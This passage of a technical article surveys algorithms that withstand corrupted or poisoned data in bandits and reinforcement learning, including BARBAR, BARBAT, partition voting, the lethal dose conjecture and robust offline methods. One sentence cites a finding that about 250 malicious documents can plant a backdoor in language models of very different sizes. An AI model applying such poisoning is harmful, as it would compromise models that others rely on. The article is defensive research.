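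This base learner needs to know C, but it works even if the attacker sees the chosen action. Ye and colleagues used COBE to remove the need to know C, but this again requires the attacker to commit before seeing the chosen action. Their result largely answers a question that Wei and colleagues left open, although it covers fewer function classes. The algorithm is efficient only if the weighted regression problem is easy to solve. It is easy for linear functions, but training a neural network does not generally guarantee the best fit.

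### Keeping every arm in play

In bandits, a single learner can achieve an additive dependence on C without layers. The main idea of BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"), the 2019 algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, is never to drop an arm permanently.

BARBAR divides the run into epochs. After each epoch, it uses only that epoch's data to estimate the gap Δ̂ between each arm and the best one. In the next epoch, it plays the arms in random order, each about λ/Δ̂² times, where λ is a constant that depends on the chosen confidence. It never sets Δ̂ below 2^−m after epoch m. This minimum halves each epoch, so the apparently best arm gets four times as many plays in each new epoch.

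The random order protects rarely played arms just as random draws protect slow layers. If an epoch of N rounds contains C units of corruption, an arm that BARBAR plays n times receives about Cn/N of them. The arm's average therefore shifts by about C/N, however rarely BARBAR plays it. An attacker must corrupt a large share of an epoch to make the best arm look bad. That mistake mainly affects the next epoch, whose uncorrupted data corrects it.

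In the two-ad example with a million page views and δ = 1%, λ is about 10,600, and the first epoch shows each ad about that many times. The 160 bot visits that made plain elimination drop A would lower A's average by only 0.4 percentage points and raise B's by 0.5.

But with this value of λ, BARBAR learns very slowly. Even without an attack, it loses about 79,000 clicks over the run if the averages match the true click rates. Plain elimination loses about 400, the layered algorithm about 4,700, and choosing at random 100,000. The proof relies on the constant, but a practical version would need a much smaller one.

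Ignoring logarithmic factors, BARBAR's regret is of order KC plus the usual sum of 1/Δ over the bad arms. If all the bad arms have gaps of about √(K/T), even the best algorithms have regret of order √(KT) on clean data. Corruption of up to about √(T/K), or 316 units with ten arms and a million rounds, does not increase this order.

#### Removing the factor K

The factor K arises because an attacker can lengthen BARBAR's epochs. Suppose nine of ten arms have an estimated gap of 0.5. BARBAR plays each of these arms 4λ times per epoch. In the fifth epoch it plays the best arm 256λ times, so the epoch lasts 292λ rounds. If the attacker corrupts part of that epoch to make all the arms look equally good, BARBAR plays each arm 1,024λ times in the sixth epoch, which then lasts 10,240λ rounds. That is about 35 times as long as the fifth, and BARBAR spends nine tenths of it on bad arms. Gupta and colleagues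 gave an example in which the loss is actually proportional to KC.

Hu and Chen (2025) solved this problem with the BARBAT algorithm in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*. BARBAT fixes the epoch lengths in advance and gives all the spare rounds to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. In the example, the fifth epoch would last 2,560λ rounds and the sixth about four times as long, whatever the attacker does. The attacker must therefore corrupt far more rounds to have the same effect.

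Trusting the apparently best arm with so many rounds is risky if it is actually a bad one. BARBAT therefore demands more confidence in its estimates as the epochs get longer. This also means that it does not need to know T. Its regret is of order

$$C + \sum_{\text{bad arms}} \frac{\log^2 T}{\Delta}$$

plus a term that does not grow with T. In the two-ad example, its own constants give a loss of about 46,000 clicks without an attack, which is less than BARBAR's but still very high.

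Follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms also use a single learner and update the probability of every arm in each round. They already had a slightly better bound, with log T instead of log² T. Hu and Chen argue that BARBAT needs less computation than these algorithms, which solve an optimisation problem in every round. It is also easier to divide among cooperating agents, who need to exchange totals only once per epoch. Each agent's share of the regret from corruption is then C divided by the number of agents.

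BARBAR and BARBAT, like the layered algorithm, work only if the attacker commits before the draw. Wang and colleagues point out that this is true of randomised methods in general. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) also avoids layers and makes the same assumption.

#### BARBAT's experiments

In the published version of their paper, *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, Hu and Chen tested BARBAT over 50,000 rounds with 12 or 16 arms and a corruption level of 2,000 or 5,000. They averaged the results over 50 trials.

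In one test with ten cooperating agents, BARBAT had lower regret per agent than all three alternatives, and its regret rose least when C increased from 2,000 to 5,000. Two of the alternatives, BARBAR and a follow-the-regularized-leader algorithm, ran separately on each agent, so part of BARBAT's advantage over them came from sharing data. The third, DRAA, also lets agents cooperate, so it is the more informative comparison.

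BARBAT also did better than follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms when playing one arm revealed the rewards of others, and than four other methods when the learner had to choose three or four arms at once. None of these comparisons included a layered algorithm, so they do not show how much better BARBAT is than one in practice.

### Why reinforcement learning still uses several learners

The natural way to extend BARBAR to reinforcement learning is to treat each policy as an arm. Chen, Du and Jamieson did roughly this, which is why their algorithm needs so much computation. With 100 states, ten actions and ten steps, there are 10^1,000 policies that choose a fixed action for every state and step. COBE needs only about log T base learners, and each can use an efficient algorithm to search through the policies.

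Follow-the-regularized-leader methods extend efficiently to MDPs, but according to Wei and colleagues, the 2021 version required uncorrupted transitions. In *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026), the attacker can also change only the losses, and the transition probabilities are fixed but not known to the learner in advance. This setting would fit an attacker who fakes clicks but cannot change which page a visitor sees next.

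For corruption of both rewards and transitions, √T + C remains the standard bound. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, still cite it as the best possible order when the learner competes against the clean environment. They also point out that if an attacker controls a single step of every episode, C grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and the bound becomes useless even though all the other steps are uncorrupted.

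Suppose a hijacked server decides which page visitors see after the fifth page of every visit. Schlisselberg and colleagues treat such a step as permanently unpredictable instead of counting the corruption. For each page the server might choose, their algorithm tracks how likely a policy is to reach a given page later in the visit. These probabilities stay the same from one visit to the next, so the algorithm can learn them even though the server's behaviour keeps changing.

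With one hijacked step, the regret over K episodes is of order HSA√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten steps per episode, 100 states and ten actions, this is 10,000√K, which is below the largest possible loss of 10K only after more than a million episodes. Each further consecutive hijacked step multiplies the bound by √(SA), about 32 in this example, so the method is practical only for very few such steps.

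The learner also has to know which steps the attacker controls. Schlisselberg and colleagues give a version that does not need this information, but its regret grows as K^(2/3) instead of √K. Regret here is the gap between the learner's reward and that of the best policy for the environment as the attacker has altered it, so a platform with low regret can still earn less than it would have without the attack.

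## What splitting the data costs

Each base learner gets only part of the data. If a learner needs n samples, N samples support N/n learners. In a partition, each poisoned sample can corrupt only one learner, so the majority stays clean as long as the attacker controls fewer than N/(2n) samples. If the clean learners disagree, fewer poisoned samples are enough to change the result of a vote.

Running learners at unequal rates gives nearly the same limit on C. A learner that handles one round in C receives about one unit of corruption, but only N/C samples. It needs n samples, so C can be at most about N/n.

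This tolerance grows with the amount of data, but the tolerance of some undefended systems does not. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor in a language model with either 600 million or 13 billion parameters, although the larger model trains on over 20 times as much data.

### The lethal dose conjecture

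In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand in classification. For a given input, let n be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner would choose the right label with a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture states that an attacker can make any learner trained on N samples do no better than random guessing on this input by adding or removing, on average, a number of samples proportional to N/n. Gao and colleagues had already shown that learning can be impossible if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data. The conjecture puts the threshold at a share of about 1/n.

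If the conjecture is right, voting over a partition is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the base learners use data as efficiently as possible. Strengthening the defence then means finding a learner that needs less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this on two image datasets by also training the base learners on altered copies of the images. The learners then reached the same accuracy with half as much data on one dataset, and with a quarter to a third as much on the other. With the data split into more, smaller blocks, the votes withstood about twice as many poisoned samples on the first dataset and about three times as many on the second.

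The conjecture has been proved for some simple problems. In one, there are m inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner can label an input only if it has seen that input before. Learning therefore takes on the order of m samples, and an attacker has to alter only the samples of the target input, which are about N/m of the N training samples. In another, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match k groups to k labels. The same argument applies with k in place of m.

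They also gave a more general argument. Suppose two possible data distributions have different correct answers, and v is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. An attacker who alters a share v of the samples on average can make data from one distribution look exactly like data from the other. Without an attacker, telling the two apart takes at least about 1/v samples. This would support the conjecture if 1/v samples were always enough, but noisy data can require about 1/v².

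For example, suppose 55% of an input's samples have label 1, the rest have label 0, and the learner has to find the more common label. The majority label among about 100 samples is right 84% of the time, so n is about 100, and with 10,000 samples N/n is also about 100. But the correct label leads by about 1,000 samples, so an attacker has to flip about 500 labels. If the share is 50.5% instead, n is about 10,000, and with a million samples N/n is still about 100, but the attacker has to flip about 5,000 labels. No single constant can cover all such cases, so the conjecture is too pessimistic about noisy labels.

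Splitting the data can lose this advantage. If we split the 10,000 samples into 99 blocks of 101, about 84 blocks vote correctly. An attacker who picks the blocks with the narrowest correct majorities can reverse the vote by flipping about 110 labels, instead of the 500 or so needed without the split. The N/n count understates how much poisoning a learner can withstand when it needs many samples mainly to average out noise.

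The conjecture has no general proof, but the same scaling appears in worst-case theory. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who changes a share ε of the samples to cause a mistake on one chosen example. When a perfect classifier exists, earlier work had put the lowest achievable error at about dε, where d measures the complexity of the set of classifiers. The paper proves that without a perfect classifier, the lowest achievable excess error is about √(dε). On clean data, the number of samples n needed to reach an error of α is about d/α in the first case, and about d/α² for an excess error of α in the second. In both cases, the attacker can therefore force the same α by changing a share of about 1/n of the samples. These results cover the hardest distributions, including those with almost evenly split labels, so they don't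 contradict the example above.

The method for noisy labels uses a random subsample only to draw up a list of candidate classifiers. It then picks one at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the classifier's error on the whole dataset. Training a learner directly on the subsample works for a simple majority, because reversing a majority of k labels usually takes about √k changes, but a more complicated learner might change its output after only a few.

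The conjecture also assumes that the attacker has a single target. According to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), the conjecture may overestimate attacks meant to cause errors everywhere, because the same poisoned samples may not work against many inputs at once. In reinforcement learning, however, one wrong action can ruin the rest of an episode.

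### How many samples a policy needs

Suppose a simulator supplies the same number of samples for every pair of a state and an action. To estimate the best achievable action values to within η, a learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\eta^2}$$

samples for S states and A actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as both a lower bound and a rate that standard algorithms achieve, apart from logarithmic factors.

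With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, each learner needs 400/(0.001 × 0.25) = 1.6 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can reach 10, so an error of 0.5 is 5% of the range. A dataset of 160 million samples is enough for 100 learners, which together tolerate 49 poisoned samples, or 0.00003% of the data.

With more learners, the same dataset tolerates more poisoning, but each learner becomes less accurate:

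| Learners | Samples each | Error of each learner | Poisoned samples that leave a clean majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 million | 0.05 | 0 |
| 25 | 6.4 million | 0.25 | 12 |
| 100 | 1.6 million | 0.5 | 49 |
| 400 | 400,000 | 1 | 199 |
| 2,500 | 64,000 | 2.5 | 1,249 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 10 | 19,999 |

Using four times as many learners makes the system tolerate about four times as much poisoning, but it doubles each learner's error. Well before the last row, the clean learners start to choose different actions, so a clean majority no longer guarantees a good decision. In the last row, the error is as large as the whole range of values. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts the minimum sample size for learning any meaningful policy at about SA/(1−γ), which is also 4,000 here.

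Learners need fewer samples in environments where the starting state has little effect on long-run reward. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) gives a rate of SAH/((1−γ)²η²), where H measures that effect. If H is 2, each learner in the example needs only 320,000 samples, so the same data can train 500 learners, which together tolerate 249 poisoned samples.

### Splitting the samples of each pair instead

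Taking a median inside each Bellman update makes better use of the data than training 100 separate policies. The 160 million samples include 400,000 for each of the 400 state-action pairs. We can split each pair's samples into 100 blocks of 4,000. An attacker can still control one pair's value by aiming 50 poisoned samples at it, so the worst-case tolerance is again 49. But if 4,000 poisoned samples are spread evenly over the pairs, each pair has only ten and at least 90 of its 100 blocks are clean, whereas the same samples could spoil all 100 separately trained policies.

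The blocks can also be smaller, because no block has to produce a good policy by itself. With 1,000 blocks of 400 samples, the attacker needs 500 poisoned samples to control one pair.

If we know that values lie between 0 and 10, the learner can clip every sample to this range and average all 400,000 without using blocks. Then 2,000 poisoned samples shift the average by at most 0.05, which repeated updates at γ = 0.9 can turn into an error of 0.5. For an error of this size, the method tolerates 2,000 poisoned samples in every pair, while 100 separate policies tolerate 49 in total. The reason is the same as in the noisy-label example. A policy needs 4,000 samples of each pair mainly to average out noise, and a single learner can do that with all the data at once.

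### Rare states and good actions

Real logs rarely cover every action equally. Suppose the best action in some state appears 50 times in a log. If we split the log at random among 100 learners, about 60 of them get no example of that action. Those learners have no evidence that the action is good, so it may lose the vote even if nobody has poisoned the data. Spreading the examples evenly would give 50 learners one example each, which is still not a majority.

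Splitting by trajectory can be even worse. If only one trajectory in the log reaches a valuable state, only one learner trains on it, and that learner has one vote. A majority vote suppresses both rare successes and poison because few learners have trained on them.

### Training and running many learners

Training 100 learners need not take more computation than training one. If each learner passes over its own block 200 times, together they process as many samples as one learner that passes over the whole dataset 200 times. But learners with little data may need longer training. For their more data-efficient learners, Wang, Levine and Feizi used 600 passes on one dataset and 1,000 on the other, compared with 200 for the original method. They also updated the networks after every 16 samples instead of every 128, which meant 24 times as many updates on the first dataset and 40 times as many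 on the second.

In reinforcement learning, the number of updates often doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so giving each learner less data may not shorten its training. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) trained a learner for three million updates in one of its analyses. A hundred learners each trained this way would need 300 million updates in total, although they could train in parallel. Voting also requires running every policy at each decision, while taking medians inside the updates produces a single policy.

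### Methods that keep the data together

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a robust form of linear regression inside the Bellman updates. The algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step, it fits the observed rewards and next-state values to known features, using a regression method that a small share of corrupted samples cannot move far. It divides the log into H parts, one for each step, but does not take a vote among them. The division simplifies the proof, and a practical version can leave it out.

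If the log covers every direction of the features, the error from corruption is of order H³ε/ξ for rewards with moderate noise. In the tabular case, ξ is the share of samples that belong to the rarest state-action pair, which is 0.25% with 400 equally common pairs. The algorithm does not require ε as an input, but the result gives no useful guarantee if ε is above ξ, because the attacker can then replace every sample of the rarest pair.

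Many logs cover only the states a reasonably good policy would reach and the actions it would take. For these logs, the algorithm lowers its estimates for poorly covered actions. Its error then grows as √ε, and it needs an upper limit on ε.

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), by the same researchers, covers learners that keep collecting data. It assumes an attacker who sees each action and its outcome before changing the reward or next state, in up to a share ε of the episodes. The learner repeatedly collects a batch of episodes, estimates the action values by regression and shifts its policy towards the better actions. If false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the standard version of this method, natural policy gradient, limits its loss to order √ε without knowing ε. An attack on one batch causes a limited error in one update, and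 the next update uses new data.

But the factors in front of √ε are large. In a tabular problem with four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound falls below the highest possible value of 10 only if ε is below about 0.025%, even with the best starting distribution. The method also needs to start some episodes in states that the best policy would visit. A version that explores on its own has an error of order d²ε^(1/7) with d features, and ε^(1/7) is still 0.52 at ε = 1%.

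If the attacker can use rewards of any size, ordinary regression fails. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a method that removes samples with unusually large effects on the fit, which gives an error of order ε^(1/4). They tested a neural-network version on six simulated movement tasks. The attacker reversed the rewards in 1% of the episodes and multiplied them by up to 64. The undefended learner failed on all six tasks, while the filtered version did about as well as it did without an attack. In a separate demonstration with a multiplier of 100, a simulated cheetah controlled by the undefended learner ended up running backwards.

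Uncertainty weighting gives unfamiliar samples less weight in the regression, as in the base learners that Ye and colleagues combined with COBE. Some practical methods measure unfamiliarity by how much several networks disagree. Xu and Chen (2025) warn in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that corrupted samples may not look uncertain. An attacker could try to exploit this by placing false records where the log already has plenty of data, but this would take more false records.

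**Quantiles over an ensemble.** Yang and colleagues' method, RIQL, trains several value networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates. It resembles the lower-quantile version of ROOM, except that all its networks train on the same data. A false record that makes a state look valuable can therefore mislead every network, and then no quantile will remove the error. The quantile makes the estimates cautious where the networks disagree, but it does not rely on a clean majority. Much of the robustness comes from other parts of the method. RIQL learns its policy by imitating logged actions, giving more weight to those that seem valuable, and it uses a loss function that limits the influence of extreme values.

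This lets RIQL work with far more corruption than a partition could handle. Yang and colleagues altered 30% of the transitions in their tests, a rate at which a random block of only ten samples has a 3% chance of being clean. But their theory does not explain the results. It covers IQL, the simpler algorithm on which they built RIQL, and at γ = 0.99 the bound exceeds the whole range of values unless the average corruption per sample is below about 0.0025%.

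Later tests were less favourable to RIQL. Xu and Chen corrupted 30% of the data in three simulated tasks, altering either only the observed states or a mixture of states, actions and rewards. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, RIQL scored 34.0 on average with random corruption, slightly less than IQL's 34.5. With corruption chosen to do harm, RIQL scored 38.2 and IQL 22.5. Training the value network to be less sensitive to small changes in its parameters raised RIQL's scores to 39.5 with random corruption and 40.1 with harmful corruption.

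### Limits that apply to every method

Even with unlimited data, some loss is unavoidable if the attacker controls a fixed share of it. For online learning, Zhang and colleagues constructed two environments that an attacker can make look alike and that no single policy can handle equally well. So for every algorithm, there is an environment in which it has at least a one-in-four chance of losing ε/(2(1−γ)) or more.

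Offline learning has a higher minimum loss because the attacker can concentrate on the rarest state-action pair. With SA pairs, at least one accounts for no more than 1/(SA) of the log. An attacker who corrupts a share ε of the whole log can shift that pair's average reward by SAε. The learner cannot tell whether the pair is really that good or the data was corrupted, and it loses at least SAHε/2 in one of the two cases. This holds even if the learner chose in advance how often to sample each pair.

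With 400 state-action pairs, ten steps and ε = 0.1%, the unavoidable offline loss is 2 out of a possible 10. The online limit for γ = 0.9 is much lower, at 0.005, because an online learner can collect more samples of a rare action that looks promising. No known method reaches the online limit without help with exploration.

An offline learner may also need a value for ε. Suppose a log has 10,000 records. Ad A appears in 100 of them and was clicked every time, while ad B appears in the rest and was clicked half the time. A is clearly better if the log is clean, but an attacker who controlled 1% of the records could have faked all 100 clicks, and A's true click rate might then be zero. Zhang and colleagues proved that any algorithm that finds the best policy from clean logs, however uneven their coverage, must lose at least 0.5 in some corrupted case like this. An online learner could check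 A's click rate by showing it again.

### Sparse models and human feedback

Splitting the data is even less attractive when there are more features than samples. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) assume that only s of the d features matter. For each step, they use all the available trajectories to fit a robust regression that looks for a model with few features. When the log covers only a good policy, the error is proportional to √(sε) instead of √(dε). If 10 of 10,000 features matter, √(sε) is about 32 times smaller. The most accurate regression requires an impractical search over sets of features, and the efficient version is less robust.

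Similar methods apply when people compare pairs of trajectories instead of giving numerical rewards. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses half of the comparisons to estimate each agent's rewards with a trimmed form of maximum likelihood, and the other half to estimate values. The final error is nearly proportional to ε if the data covers everything, and to √ε if it covers only an equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it.

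*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses uncertainty weighting as the comparisons arrive. An attacker can flip up to C of the answers after seeing them, and the learner is given this limit. The algorithm weights each comparison before its answer arrives, giving less weight to those it has little information about. The regret from corruption then grows only in proportion to C. The learner tries to improve its worst outcomes, which makes it more vulnerable to false answers. If it optimises only the worst 5% of outcomes, the corruption term is 20 times as large as it would be for average reward, while the term for ordinary sampling error is only about 4.5 times as large.

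### When to split

Splitting the data to train separate policies makes sense if the user needs a certificate and expects a limited number of poisoned records, rather than a fixed percentage. Withstanding m poisoned records takes at least 2m + 1 learners. The user can first train a few learners on blocks of the size the full partition would use. If these policies perform badly or often disagree, the full vote will not offer much protection. If the user can change the learning algorithm itself, medians or trimmed means inside the updates will usually need less data.

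Unequal rates are an option for online learning when the user has no useful upper limit on C. They require an attacker who commits before each random draw and a run of at least about nC episodes, which is a million if a learner needs n = 10,000 episodes and the attacker corrupts C = 100. If the user knows a reasonable limit on C, a single learner with wider confidence intervals is simpler and often has a better guarantee.

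If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, it is usually better not to split the data. At ε = 1%, each block would have to contain fewer than 50 samples, and few policies can learn anything from so little. The user can clip values that have a known range, and use trimming or robust regression for the rest. For offline data, the user should also check how often the log contains the actions that a good policy needs. If one of these actions makes up less than ε of the log, the attacker can replace every record of it, and no method can recover its value from the log alone.
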